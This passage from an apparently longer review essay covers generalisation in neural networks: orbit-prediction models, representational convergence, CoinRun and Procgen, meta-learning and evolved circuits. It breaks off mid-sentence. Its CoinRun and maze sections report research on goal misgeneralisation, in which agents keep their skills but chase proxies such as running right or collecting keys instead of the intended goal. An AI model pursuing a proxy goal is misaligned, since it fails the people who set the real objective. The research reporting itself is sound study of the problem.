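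Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Kepler to Newton* that the design of the orbit network caused much of the failure. The first problem they identify is that each coordinate is divided into 7,000 bins, whose symbols start out unrelated, so the network has to learn from the data which ones are neighbours. In the published network, they found that a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these symbols with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. A network needs accurate positions to calculate distances, which it needs to calculate forces.

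In a simpler experiment with points on sine waves, they found that the error in this map was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally accurate.

Giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers removes this problem, but small errors then build up as the network predicts further ahead from its own predictions, until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Vafa and colleagues had tried ordinary numbers and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the earlier positions during training so that the network learned to handle such errors, and ordinary numbers then worked better than bins.

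That still didn't produce Newton's account of the orbits. Given 100 earlier positions, the network represented the dimensions of the planet's elliptical path, as in Kepler's description. A linear probe recovered these with an R² of about 0.998, and the forces with about 0.9. When the network could see only the last two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the forces and 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough to calculate the next from the force, but too few to fit an ellipse. Even so, the network with the longer history predicted more accurately.

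This reply makes a good case that the orbit experiment doesn't reveal a general limit of transformers, but it is less convincing as evidence that the two-position network learned a reusable law. Liu and colleagues simulated a single planet and always used the same mass for the sun, so the force depended only on the planet's position. For such a smooth function of two numbers, the score of 0.999 should be compared with an untrained network's. Their evidence also comes from probes, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested transfer by fine-tuning.

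Restricting the input to two positions worked because the researchers already knew that Newton's law requires no more history than that. Training on several physical quantities at once would be another way to discourage curve-fitting, and would test more directly whether the orbit network failed because it had only one task.

### Whether more tasks leave fewer representations

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations grow more alike and approach a shared statistical model of the world. The hypothesis predicts this even when the networks differ in design and one learns from images and another from text. Its name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

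Park quotes and tests one of their arguments, that fewer representations are adequate for many tasks than for a few. Suppose a network must answer questions about distances between cities. An upside-down or mirrored map gives the same distances, so any of these versions would work. If the network must also give compass directions, only maps with the right orientation will work. Each new task can rule out representations, but it can't make an inadequate one adequate for the whole set.

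This argument is logically valid, but it doesn't fully support the hypothesis. It compares a set of tasks with a larger set that includes it, so it doesn't explain why networks with no tasks in common should form similar representations. Park's networks did, presumably because all their tasks depended on the same coordinates. Similar representations may not form when the tasks depend on different facts.

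Adding tasks can also rule out some representations and still leave infinitely many adequate ones. The freedom that Braun and colleagues found in linear networks would remain even if a network had to pass all seven of Park's tasks, because later layers could unscramble its map. Something else, such as a training bias toward simple solutions, is needed to explain why networks learn similar maps.

A preference for simple solutions can lead networks to agree even without training on many tasks. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) notes that on many neuroscience tasks, this bias is strong enough that different networks trained on the same task reach effectively the same solution. Whether solutions become more alike also depends on whether one compares the networks' activity or their weights. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy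 across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) found that more complex tasks made the networks' activity over time more similar but their weights more different.

Researchers also disagree about whether large networks are converging at all. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues argue that the usual comparisons can exaggerate similarity. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises their case, similarity scores can rise with network size or when researchers combine scores from many pairs of layers, for instance by keeping the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues compared each score with what the same networks would score by chance on shuffled inputs.

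After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity in larger networks mostly disappeared for CKA and other measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. It remained for measures of whether two networks place the same items next to each other.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They agree that the original evidence concerned neighbours, and so supports much less than the complete agreement the hypothesis claims. But they show that correcting the best score across layers can by itself remove the trend in CKA. They think it is still an open question whether the whole arrangement converges.

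These objections weaken Park's result less, although it also relies on CKA. Park's networks all had the same design and were compared separately at each layer, so neither larger networks nor a search for the best pair of layers can explain why CKA rose with the number of tasks. But results from small networks that learn about one set of coordinates are weak evidence about language and image models.

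Even researchers who accept that representations converge disagree about what this means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, because the networks might share spurious correlations. It suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may have to analyse representations through tasks.

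Vafa and colleagues trained networks of five different designs on Othello, and all of them tended to group boards by their legal moves. Although the networks agreed on this grouping, it can hinder transfer because it blurs differences between boards that other tasks depend on.

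## CoinRun: skills that transfer and goals that do not

Most of the networks described so far made predictions. An agent that acts has to learn both how to get around its environment and what to aim for, and it may carry only one of these over to a new situation. Some of the clearest evidence of this comes from CoinRun, a simple video game with computer-generated levels.

### How many levels it takes

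*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents trained by reinforcement learning cope with new levels. The agent starts at the far left and must reach a coin at the far right while avoiding saws, pits and moving enemies. The coin gives the only reward. A program builds each level from a random number that determines its length, platforms and obstacles, so researchers can generate as many levels as they like and keep some for testing.

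They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply. Some agents used a simple network with three image-processing layers, and others used a deeper network. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs.

| Training levels | Simple network, training levels | Simple network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
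| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of them but only two-thirds of new levels. For the deeper network, the gap between success on training levels and on new ones shrank from 33 percentage points to 19 with 500 training levels and to 2 with 4,000. The simple network needed about 16,000 training levels to reach a 2-point gap.

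Extra data can't explain this, because every agent trained for 256 million steps. The agents with unlimited levels played about two million of them. At that rate, an agent with 100 levels would play each about 20,000 times, and one with 16,000 levels would play each about 125 times.

The deeper network generalised from fewer levels, whereas the small regression model of Raventós and colleagues needed more tasks when it was made wider or deeper. The two CoinRun networks differ in more than size, but larger networks also generalised better in later tests that only widened the deeper design. More capacity therefore doesn't always favour memorising. As with modular division, a larger network may learn the general solution faster.

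Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on 500 levels while sometimes replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one, which improved generalisation more than weight decay did. One likely reason is that a random action takes the agent off any route it has memorised.

The number of levels needed depends on the game. In a maze game where the agent saw only its immediate surroundings, the gap was still 12 points with 16,000 levels and fell below one point only with 64,000. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins, even the score on the training levels rose, from 10.4 with 1,600 levels to 15.2 with 409,600. The researchers think larger sets contain more levels that teach skills useful in other levels.

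Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to 16 games, known as Procgen. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order. These agents became competent at the first several levels, but presenting the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

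These scores come from the methods of 2018 and 2019. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a competition that used Procgen as its test, and *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) still trains on 500 CoinRun levels. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that standard algorithms still leave significant gaps in all 16 Procgen games. This doesn't contradict the finding that enough levels can close the gap, because the usual test allows only 200 or 500 training levels.

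### A coin that never moves

All of these CoinRun levels had the coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on such levels, then tested them with the coin in a random place. Their standard training set had 100,000 levels, ten times as many as any Procgen game had needed to close the gap between training and test performance.

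The agents still jumped and dodged competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the one it was trained on. That other goal, here "move right", is a *proxy* for the intended one.

The 100,000 levels vary a great deal, but running right and going to the coin earn the same reward in all of them.

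The researchers then placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and higher percentages reduced it further. Even agents that had never trained with a displaced coin missed it less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so the coin had some influence on them.

### Two proxies in one agent

The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation, which trains two parts together. The *actor* chooses actions, and the *critic* predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation. Training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic predicted. In these agents, both parts used the same network to process the image.

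Langosco and colleagues collected 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic predicted much more reward near the end of a level than elsewhere, but a visible coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. The researchers then made the wall at the end passable. The critic's predictions peaked just before the wall, so an agent heading for whatever the critic rated most highly should have stopped there. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

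The critic had therefore learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to go right, probably because they have different tasks. The critic needs to detect when a reward is close, and a tall wall reliably indicates that. The actor only needs to pick an action, and moving right is usually a good one. Training levels ended at the coin, so the agent never experienced what happened beyond the wall.

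This makes the problem harder to fix, because an actor could still follow a proxy even if its critic had learned the intended goal. It also shows that the actor and critic can share a representation of the screen but have learned different goals.

### Which kind of variety matters

CoinRun varied the platforms, gaps and enemies, so an agent needed general movement skills to do well. The coin's position relative to the end of the level never changed, so the agent did not need to learn that the coin mattered. The variety of layouts may be necessary for goal misgeneralisation, because an agent trained on a handful of levels would probably memorise its moves and get stuck on new levels before its goal could affect the outcome.

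Varying the goal's location a little during training may not be enough to teach an agent the intended goal. In a Procgen game where a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the top right corner during training, and the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training. Larger regions made the agent better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This makes sense, since heading for the corner is still a good start if the cheese is always near it.

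Agents can also learn to pursue a proxy that matches the goal only imperfectly. In another game, agents earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Some even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys they held.

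*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why goal misgeneralization may persist even when a few training levels separate the proxy from the goal. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes, the best possible score in each maze is 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops at any policy within 0.02 of the best average score, it may stop at this one. The mouse could then fail in nearly every maze after training if the cheese is usually elsewhere.

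Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead choose training levels by *regret*, the difference between the best possible score in a level and the agent's score. A mouse that ignores the cheese and runs to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it is far away, so a program that selects levels with high regret will keep moving the cheese away from the corner. They prove that if the agent's largest regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average score will be within ε of the best on any mix of those levels. This holds when the agent can see the whole level.

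In their experiments, agents trained by regret-based methods were more robust than agents trained on a fixed mix of levels, though some still followed the proxy. The method doesn't require anyone to know the proxy in advance, but the program must be able to generate levels where the proxy fails, and the reward must be correct in those levels.

The theorem about averages shows only that a mouse could learn the wrong goal, not that it will, so it is consistent with the large benefit of displacing 2% of the coins.

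### The learner's own biases

One objection is that a fixed coin can't explain why agents learned to move right, since "go to the coin" fitted the training levels equally well. Something in the learner must have favoured the proxy. Langosco and colleagues accept this, and expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler to detect than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback.

An agent trained to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it seemed to prefer colour to shape.

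Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this preference by training over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the game, and concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one colour channel. A digital image stores separate amounts of red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent that looked only for green would therefore go to the yellow gem and ignore the red line. The choice of channel was arbitrary, and repeating the training from a different random start could change the agent's preference.

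Biases, and sometimes chance, do determine which proxy an agent learns, but we can observe the effect of displacing coins without knowing those biases. The same kind of network, trained by the same method, became much more likely to go to the coin when 2% of its training levels had displaced coins. Variation in training determines which goals earn a high reward, and the learner's biases affect which of those goals it learns.

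### One goal after another

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens when the goal changes during training. Their agents moved through small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. All the agents trained on one goal for three million steps, and some then trained on a second goal for three million more.

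The researchers tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using every pair from a set of 24 objects (276 pairs). Some of the objects had colours or shapes that had never been goals. They ran each pair 100 times and recorded which object the agent reached first. From these results they calculated a score for each object, separately for each agent. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach first more often in about 90% of pairs left out of the calculation. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although training had never required them to choose between two goals.

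Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour, although the results with the yellow gem had suggested the opposite. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the walls were also black. But an agent trained on a red diamond mostly preferred red objects, so the result depended on the particular colour and shape.

Agents kept some of their old preferences after the goal changed. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross favoured blue objects and diamonds more than an agent trained only on the red cross did. When two goals shared a feature, the agent came to prefer that feature more strongly and learned less about the later goal's new features.

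Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises the value of the current goal to a fixed target, about 1.43 in their fit, and features that are easier to learn take a larger share of the increase. If the features don't affect one another, the rule is

change in a feature's value = (its strength / total strength of the goal's features) · (target − goal's current value)

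The fitted strengths are about 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond. Starting from values of zero, this simplified rule gives:

| Goals in training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.95 |

After training on the red diamond, the agent already values red at 0.81. The value of the red cross therefore starts more than halfway to the target, which leaves less value for the cross shape to gain. Nothing lowers the value of diamonds, so the agent keeps its preference for them.

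The model also turns values into choices. The chance that the agent reaches object A first, rather than object B or neither, is

e^(value of A) / (1 + e^(value of A) + e^(value of B))

Suppose an agent places no value on rings or the color blue and can choose between a red ring and a blue cross. If it trained only on the red cross, it has a 31% chance of reaching the ring first and a 50% chance of reaching the blue cross first. If it trained on the red diamond before the red cross, its preference reverses even though its most recent goal is the same, with a 52% chance of reaching the ring first and a 29% chance of reaching the blue cross first.

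The full model, which also allows training on one feature to change the value of another, used 57 fitted constants for 298 agents. Its average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for guessing equally among the three outcomes. A version that used only the latest goal had an error of 0.204, while one that ignored the order of the goals had an error of 0.153. This is strong evidence that earlier goals matter, but it suggests that their order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

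Each of these agents came from a single training run, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a different random start can change an agent's preferences. The averages across many agents are therefore more reliable than the result for any one agent. Brown and Young also used only one network design and sequences of at most two goals.

Their results suggest that changing the goal helps only if the change makes the proxy fail. An agent that goes to red objects will do equally well when its goal switches from a red diamond to a red cross, and the switch strengthens its preference for red. If training put a blue cross and a red diamond in the same maze and rewarded only the cross, the agent would earn less reward by going to red objects.

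## Meta-learning: training on a new task in every episode

Brown and Young's agents trained on each goal long enough to form lasting preferences for its colour and shape. If the goal changes in every episode, such a preference matches the new goal only by chance. Training on constantly changing tasks can instead produce a network that is good at working out new tasks, which is the aim of meta-learning.

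### Learning at two speeds

Meta-learning works on two timescales. Over many episodes, training slowly adjusts the network's weights. Within an episode, the network adapts through its memory, which may be a recurrent network's internal state or a transformer's access to its earlier inputs. After training, researchers freeze the weights for testing, so whatever the network learns about a new task exists only in its memory.

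In an invented example, an agent has two buttons and gets ten presses per episode. One button gives a point per press, and a coin toss before each episode decides which. An agent that always presses the left button scores 5 points on average. An agent that presses left once, remembers whether it gave a point, and then stays or switches scores 10 points half the time and 9 the other half, an average of 9.5. Training favours weights that produce the second strategy, although nobody programmed the agent to experiment.

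If there were only 20 rooms, each with its own wallpaper and a winning button that never changed, an agent could earn all 10 points by memorising the button for each room. Ritter's learner similarly benefited from stored answers when a barcode came back. But an agent that had only memorised the buttons might keep pressing the wrong one in a 21st room.

The review *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* calls the result of the slow learning a "prior" over tasks, meaning a set of expectations about a new task before any evidence from it. The experimenting agent's prior is that exactly one button gives points and that it will keep giving them. If the winning button switched after every press, this prior would be wrong, and the agent would earn at most one point per episode.

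### How many tasks a network needs

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) measured when a network switches from memorizing tasks to learning them from examples. They made their tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they replaced every pixel with a random mixture of all the pixels, using the same mixtures throughout the task, and shuffled the ten labels. A transformer received a sequence of 100 scrambled images and had to predict each label from the image and the labelled images before it. Ten labels can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, so the transformer could only guess at first on a new task.

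The researchers also trained a simpler network that saw one image at a time, without any labelled examples. This network could only store tasks, and the number it could store grew in proportion to its size. The transformer's behaviour changed as they added training tasks:

- With few tasks, it memorised them all. It was accurate from the first image of a sequence and didn't improve.
- With more tasks, it improved during the sequence, but only on tasks from training. It was using the examples to identify which stored task it faced.
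- With at least 8,192 tasks, it also improved during sequences from new tasks. It could even learn to classify scrambled pictures of clothing after training only on digits.

Kirsch and colleagues looked at the last change more closely by training a small transformer 32 times at each of several pool sizes. Nearly every run either memorised or generalised. Some runs began to generalise at about 6,000 tasks, and all of them did with larger pools. Near the transition, then, the number of tasks determines only how likely a run is to generalise, and the random start of training determines whether it does.

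The runs that generalised also had a lower training loss than those that memorised, because a fixed-size network could not store the larger pools well. But in the regression experiments, memorising would have fitted the training tasks better.

However, adding tasks made training harder. In one experiment with 65,536 tasks, the loss hardly changed for about 35,000 steps and then fell sharply. Larger pools of tasks made this flat period longer, and some networks were still stuck when training ended at 50,000 steps. Processing more tasks in each step shortened the flat period, and using the same label order in a fixed share of the training sequences removed it completely. The network first memorised that order, which helped it learn to handle the others.

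A network's memory also affects what it can learn within an episode. Across several designs, Kirsch and colleagues found that memory size predicted performance on new tasks better than the number of weights did. After 99 examples of a new digit task, the transformer classified 74% of images correctly, while an LSTM, an older recurrent design with a much smaller memory, classified 25% correctly.

### Invented words with changing meanings

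In the 1980s, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack *systematicity*, the ability to combine known parts in new ways. For example, a child who learns what "skip" means can immediately understand "skip twice". Lake and Baroni tried to teach a network this ability by giving it a new miniature language in every episode (*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, 2023).

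The words in these languages stand for coloured circles or for operations on them. In the language that the researchers used for testing, "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue. The learner has to work out the operations from examples such as these:

- "dax fep" gives red, red, red.
- "wif blicket dax" gives green, red, green.
- "dax kiki lug" gives blue, red.

"Fep" repeats the preceding colour three times. "Blicket" puts the second colour between two copies of the first. "Kiki" puts the output of everything to its right before the output of everything to its left. A learner who understands these rules can answer "wif blicket dax kiki lug", which combines two of them. The part before "kiki" gives green, red, green, and "lug" gives blue, so the answer is blue, green, red, green.

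In another episode, "fep" might mean green and "dax" might double the preceding colour, so that "fep dax" gives green, green. Each training language had four colour words and three operations, drawn from a pool of eight words and six colours. If every assignment is equally likely, "dax" means red in only one episode in twelve. There is little point in storing that meaning in the weights, but a method for working out meanings from examples is useful in every episode.

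Lake and Baroni trained a transformer with 1.4 million weights on 100,000 such episodes. They compared it with 25 people, who saw 14 examples and had to respond to ten new instructions. The network's results come from the most systematic of ten training runs.

| | People | Network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers to new instructions | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
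| Errors that translated each word into one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The close match in accuracy is less impressive because the researchers replaced some of the correct answers in the training data with the kinds of mistakes people make, at about the same rate. The network's answers in the table are random samples from the answers it rated as plausible. When it gave only its most likely answer, it got everything right, which is better evidence that it had learned to use new words systematically.

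The comparison also doesn't show that people solve the task the way the network does, because a hand-written program that had the correct rules and made human-like mistakes predicted people's answers about as well.

Lake and Baroni trained another network on languages whose word meanings kept changing, but every question repeated one of the examples, so the network could answer by copying. It was far worse at predicting people's answers. As in CoinRun, varying the tasks helps only if they require the ability that the researchers want.

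The method also worked on two standard tests. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into a series of actions. In one version, training includes a single example of "jump", and the test uses "jump" in longer commands. An ordinary transformer got 99.27% of these wrong. When the researchers swapped the meanings of words between training episodes, the error rate fell to 0.22%. In COGS, a network translates English sentences into their logical form, and there the error rate on new uses of words fell from 6.08% to 0.87%.

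But the network got every answer wrong on SCAN tests that required longer series of actions than it had seen in training, and on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS. Swapping words had taught it to put new words into familiar structures but not to build new ones.

This supports the main criticism of the work, that the training episodes supply the structure being tested. Lake and Baroni kept the test language out of training, including versions that only swapped its words and colours. But each training language had the same number of colour words and operations, and its rules all came from one template. The network therefore practised on 100,000 closely related problems.

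Lake and Baroni largely accept this limit. They conclude that their method works when a new episode resembles those in training, and that it won't by itself let a standard network handle episodes that don't, though they report that their best network could infer some rules that had not appeared in training. Their result is good evidence against the claim that an ordinary network can't be systematic, but it doesn't explain how a learner could become systematic without a teacher who already knows which structure it needs. They also acknowledge that children don't learn from thousands of artificial grammars.

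### Games assembled from parts

Lake and Baroni used text-based languages. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, applied a similar idea to agents that move around a simulated three-dimensional world. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, in which a program generates both the landscape and the rules of the game.

Each goal in XLand combines simple conditions, such as holding a yellow sphere, being near a black pyramid or seeing an opponent. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is not to be seen. There are about 200 basic conditions. If each goal can be reached in three alternative ways, each with three conditions, there are more than 10¹⁸ goals and more than 10³⁷ two-player games.

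The agent receives its goal as an input, so it doesn't have to discover what the game rewards. But it isn't told when it earns a reward, and must recognise for itself when it has met the goal. Stooke and colleagues found that agents learned much better when a program kept adjusting the training tasks to their current performance than when it picked tasks at random.

One agent trained on 700,000 games could play Capture the Flag, although none of those games was a version of it. The agent also earned some reward on every held-out task that people could solve, but this is a fairly low standard because meeting the goal for a moment counts. The goal of Capture the Flag in XLand combines conditions that were already familiar to the agent, such as having the black cube on the blue floor and not on the red one. The test therefore shows that the agent could handle new combinations of known parts,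 which few tests of reinforcement learning had attempted on such a scale. It doesn't show whether the agent could handle a new kind of condition.

### Learning by trial and error in XLand

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team extended XLand with rules about how objects interact. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, a purple cube might replace them both. The program can hide these rules from the agent, which then has to experiment to work out how to reach its goal, even when the goal is clear.

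The team's agent, AdA, gets several attempts at each task, called trials, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. Everything returns to its starting place after each trial, but AdA keeps its memory until the episode ends. Suppose it must bring a cube to the right one of three spheres, and a wrong choice destroys the cube. If it remembers what it has tried, its chance of success is 1/3 on the first trial, 2/3 on the second and 1 on the third. Without memory, the chance would stay at 1/3.

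Most randomly generated tasks are too hard or too easy to learn from, so the team tested two ways to select tasks. One compared AdA's scores with those of an agent that did nothing, and used a task only if the scores suggested that AdA could learn from it. The other kept an archive of tasks with high estimated regret, the measure that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used to select mazes. Both worked much better than choosing tasks at random. The archive worked best, especially when AdA had many trials.

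AdA's test set had 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator and 30 hand-designed single-player tasks. With extra trials, AdA improved on more than 80% of the generated tasks. It could make use of up to 13 trials, although training episodes had at most six.

On the hand-designed tasks, AdA improved about as quickly as human players. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because the players reported delays in the game's response to their controls. AdA failed a few tasks that people could solve. One required using an object as a tool to move another object. People find this obvious, but the generated tasks hardly ever involved it, even though the generator had more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

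The team also varied the number of training tasks. A small pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games to make 200 million tasks, and a large pool combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games to make 25 billion. Agents trained on the large pool scored higher on held-out tasks, and the difference was greater for a larger network. The team suggests that large networks are especially prone to overfitting a smaller pool, which means learning too much that is specific to it.

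A network might overfit even 200 million tasks if the number of distinct worlds and games matters more than the number of tasks. An agent would meet each of the 4,000 worlds in many tasks and could learn its layout. The large pool had both more worlds and more games, so we can't tell from the experiment which made the difference.

Increasing the size of AdA's transformer from 6 million to 265 million weights raised scores overall, particularly when AdA had more trials. The benefit also depended on the complexity of the tasks, and simple environments could limit it.

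Longer memories helped in a similar way. Five trials last at most 1,500 steps, yet performance on five trials kept improving as the memory grew from a nominal 1,800 steps to 4,200. Those figures include information that reaches the network only indirectly, through several layers, and direct access seems to have been easier for the network to use. A recurrent network without direct access to earlier moments failed to adapt, but adding that access recovered most of the transformer's advantage.

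These comparisons used one training run for each setting, though the team had seen little variation between runs. They are good evidence that fast adaptation depends on memory and on which tasks are chosen, as well as on how many there are.

### Learning a learning rule

AdA's slow learning shaped how it used its memory. In another form of meta-learning, the slow process produces a rule for updating other agents' weights.

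Memory-based meta-learners can depend heavily on their training environments. *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives* (2019) trained one on two simulated environments, a lunar lander and a running robot, and it failed completely on a third, a hopping robot. With only two training environments, the learner may have learned just to tell which of them it was in. The paper's method instead learned an objective for training new agents. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes that method as generalising from a few simulated robots to others.

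The most ambitious version is DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe on the project page for their *Nature* paper. In ordinary reinforcement learning, researchers write the equation that turns an agent's rewards and predictions into changes to its weights. In DiscoRL, a second network, the *meta-network*, does this job. It starts with random weights, so its first rule is useless, and improves as follows:

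1. Many agents act in different environments.
2. Each agent changes its own weights using the rule that the meta-network provides.
3. The program measures how well the agents perform and calculates how to change the meta-network so that its rule would have made them perform better.

The fast learning takes place in the agents' weights, and the slow learning in the meta-network. Afterward, researchers can use the rule to train a new agent from scratch, even one with a much larger network. The rule doesn't contain the moves for any game, so it is less able to store answers than AdA's weights are, although it could still suit some kinds of game better than others.

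Oh and colleagues discovered one rule, Disco57, by training on 57 Atari games. They tested it on two collections outside its training set, the Procgen games and DMLab-30 (a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds). They then added both collections to the training set to produce a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on a survival game, a dungeon game and a box-pushing puzzle, none of which had been used in training. The rules worked well in environments that looked very different from those in training and required different actions.

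Performance improved with the number, variety and complexity of the training environments, but also with the total amount of experience. Disco103's training set was larger and harder than Disco57's, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of variety.

Experiments with simpler games come closer to doing so. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) notes that the 2020 work compared only three sets of environments, which differed in both the number and type of tasks. It then trained the same kind of learned rule on different numbers of levels from a simple grid game and tested it on simplified Atari games. Training on more levels led to significantly better performance on the unseen games. When the number of levels was the same, levels people had designed to pose important challenges worked better than random ones.

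*Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) searched through possible algorithms instead of training a meta-network, and it also reports better results from training on more environments. One of its comparisons only added a lunar lander task to a pole-balancing task, so its evidence covers a very small range of environments.

### Whether good features are enough

A network may learn new tasks quickly because it has acquired a good representation and only a small part of it needs to change for each task, rather than because it has learned how to learn. Researchers have debated this mainly in relation to MAML, a 2017 method that searches for starting weights from which a little ordinary training is enough to solve a new task.

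In 2019, Raghu and colleagues argued that MAML works mostly by *feature reuse*, meaning that its starting weights already detect the features that new tasks require, so there is little left to learn. Tian and colleagues went further in 2020, proposing that ordinary training can produce a representation that does as well as meta-learning. For example, a network that has learned to classify hundreds of animals already detects ears, fur and stripes, so it might need only a new final layer to recognise an okapi from five photographs.

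This depends on how diverse the tasks are. Ears look much the same in every task that uses photographs of animals. But each scrambled-image task mixes the pixels differently, so a feature that detects a loop in one task detects nothing meaningful in the next. Kirsch and colleagues compared several methods after training on scrambled digits. The table gives each method's accuracy on the 100th image of a new task, after 99 labelled examples.

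| Method | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR10 photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training on the 99 examples | 70.3% | 50.8% | 14.8% |
| MAML | 53.7% | 48.4% | 17.4% |
| Transformer learning in context | 73.7% | 62.2% | 19.4% |

MAML did worse than ordinary training on digits and clothing, so its starting weights seem to have helped little there. Kirsch and colleagues suggest that feature reuse is less useful across such a wide range of tasks. That is plausible, but the table doesn't test it directly because it compares whole methods that differ in many ways.

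In their paper, however, good features improved accuracy on photographs much more than replacing MAML with in-context learning did. The researchers took features from a network trained on ordinary photographs, scrambled those instead of the raw pixels, and again trained the transformer only on digits. Its accuracy on CIFAR10 rose from 19% to about 45%, though it still had to work out each new task from its examples.

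The two explanations are compatible, since tasks can share features, a way of learning, or both. In the animal example, the same features stay useful across tasks. In Lake and Baroni's episodes, a fixed representation of "dax" as red would soon have been wrong, so the network had to learn how to work out the word's meaning.

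## Evolved networks whose goals change but share parts

Lake and Baroni's network could work out each new language from the examples it was given. A circuit in simulated evolution gets no examples when its goal changes, and it keeps only its wiring from earlier goals. If the goals keep changing but always share the same parts, the wiring may develop corresponding parts.

To simulate evolution, a program scores a population of networks on a goal, copies the better ones with small random changes (*mutations*), and repeats this for thousands of generations. The resulting networks usually have connections running everywhere, while living things are much more modular. *Evolution of Modularity*, a summary of a chapter by the biologist Uri Alon, gives the example that changing specific genes can turn a fly's antennae into legs. Biologists have long disagreed about where this modularity comes from,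 and one proposed source is changing goals.

### Two goals with the same halves

Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, evolved logic circuits built from NAND gates. A NAND gate outputs "false" only when both its inputs are true, and enough of these gates can compute any logical function. One pair of goals was

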